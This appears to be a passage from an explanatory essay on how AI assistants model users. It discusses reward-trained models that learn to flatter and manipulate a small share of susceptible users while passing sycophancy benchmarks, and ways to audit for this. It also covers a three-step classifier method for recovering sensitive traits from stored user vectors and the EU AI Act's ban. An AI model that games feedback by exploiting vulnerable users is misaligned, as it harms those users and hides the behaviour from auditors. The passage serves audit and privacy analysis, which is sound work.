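Standard tests largely missed this behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training improved models' scores on these benchmarks but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

An auditor can list how an assistant treats each type its developers designed, but that list will miss any types the developers don't know about. An auditor who tested 100 random users from Williams and colleagues' population would find two susceptible users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

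Nobody can list every possible user vector, but some systems that use them are easier to audit than this suggests. In a factorized reward model, the harmful response scores higher than the harmless one whenever

v · (f_harmful − f_harmless) > 0

where v is the user vector and each f lists a response's features. Suppose the features are flattery and accuracy, with values of (0.9, 0.2) for a harmful response and (0.1, 0.8) for a sound one. The difference is (0.8, −0.6). For a user with the vector (2, 1), the result is 1.0, so the reward model favours the harmful response. For a user with the vector (1, 2), it is −0.4, so the sound response wins.

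An auditor could run this calculation on every stored vector and find the people most at risk. It works only for pairs of responses the auditor thinks to compare, and it does not detect guesses the language model makes internally.

### Consent and privacy

People can't consent to influence they don't know about. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it arguably manipulative to match messages to someone's personality without their awareness or control, and it lays the groundwork for software that would alert them. But an alert may not be enough, since *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that ads matched to personality kept an advantage even when people had been warned. A readable label, such as "anxious about health", at least lets a user delete the information used to tailor the messages, if the assistant allows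 it.

Hiding the labels does not make a profile private. Someone with access to a company's user vectors could recover a sensitive trait in three steps:

1. Find some users whose trait is known, perhaps because they mentioned it.
2. Train a classifier to predict the trait from their vectors.
3. Apply the classifier to everyone else.

Deleting the trait from the original data does not prevent this if other information correlates with it. Matz and Kosinski (2019) point out that computers can estimate political ideology and sexual orientation from records such as Facebook Likes, tweets and purchases.

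A type usually reveals less about a user than a set of scores does, because it contains less information. If a million users are spread evenly across five types, each type has 200,000 members. Six scales with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, with only 64 users in each, so a leaked set of scores comes close to identifying someone. But a type can also expose its members. If most people in one are transplant patients, anyone who learns that a user belongs to it can guess that the user is one too.

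A vector of preferences may reveal less than a history of Likes. Demographics predicted little about how generously Raj's raters scored responses, so those scores also reveal little about the raters' demographics. But many weak clues can add up to a good guess, so developers should try to recover sensitive traits from their users' vectors before deciding to store them.

### The European Union's ban

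Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

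The ban protects both individuals and groups, so a company can't avoid it by replacing types with user vectors. It also covers systems that have this effect without having it as their objective, so it could apply to a model that learned from feedback to target vulnerable people, even if its developer didn't intend that.

Being gullible or dependent on a chatbot does not count as a vulnerability under this ban unless it results from one of the listed causes. A separate ban in the same article, on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, may cover some of these other cases, though it also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. User vectors could make violations harder to prove, because a regulator would have to show that a set of unnamed numbers represented someone's financial situation. A type called "in debt" would be useful evidence of that.

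### What the objective rewards

Whether an assistant tries to exploit users depends much more on its objective than on the form of its user model, though the form affects how easily an auditor can find exploitation and how much a leak reveals. An assistant rewarded for how well patients understand their blood tests a week later would gain little from flattering them, however detailed its user model. If it were rewarded for immediate approval instead, it could gain from flattery even if its user model recorded only that some users like it. Changing the objective is not a complete solution, because Williams and colleagues expect any form of feedback to be at least somewhat open to gaming.

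The objective also determines how much a manipulative system gains from a more precise user model. If a manipulative reply gains one point when it works and loses one when it fails, it raises the expected score whenever its chance of success is above 50%, and a rough guess about the user may be enough. If a failure loses nine points, perhaps because the developer weights complaints heavily, the chance of success has to be above 90%. Heavier penalties would therefore protect most users from crude attempts, but a system with a very precise user model could still find people on whom manipulation was likely enough to work.
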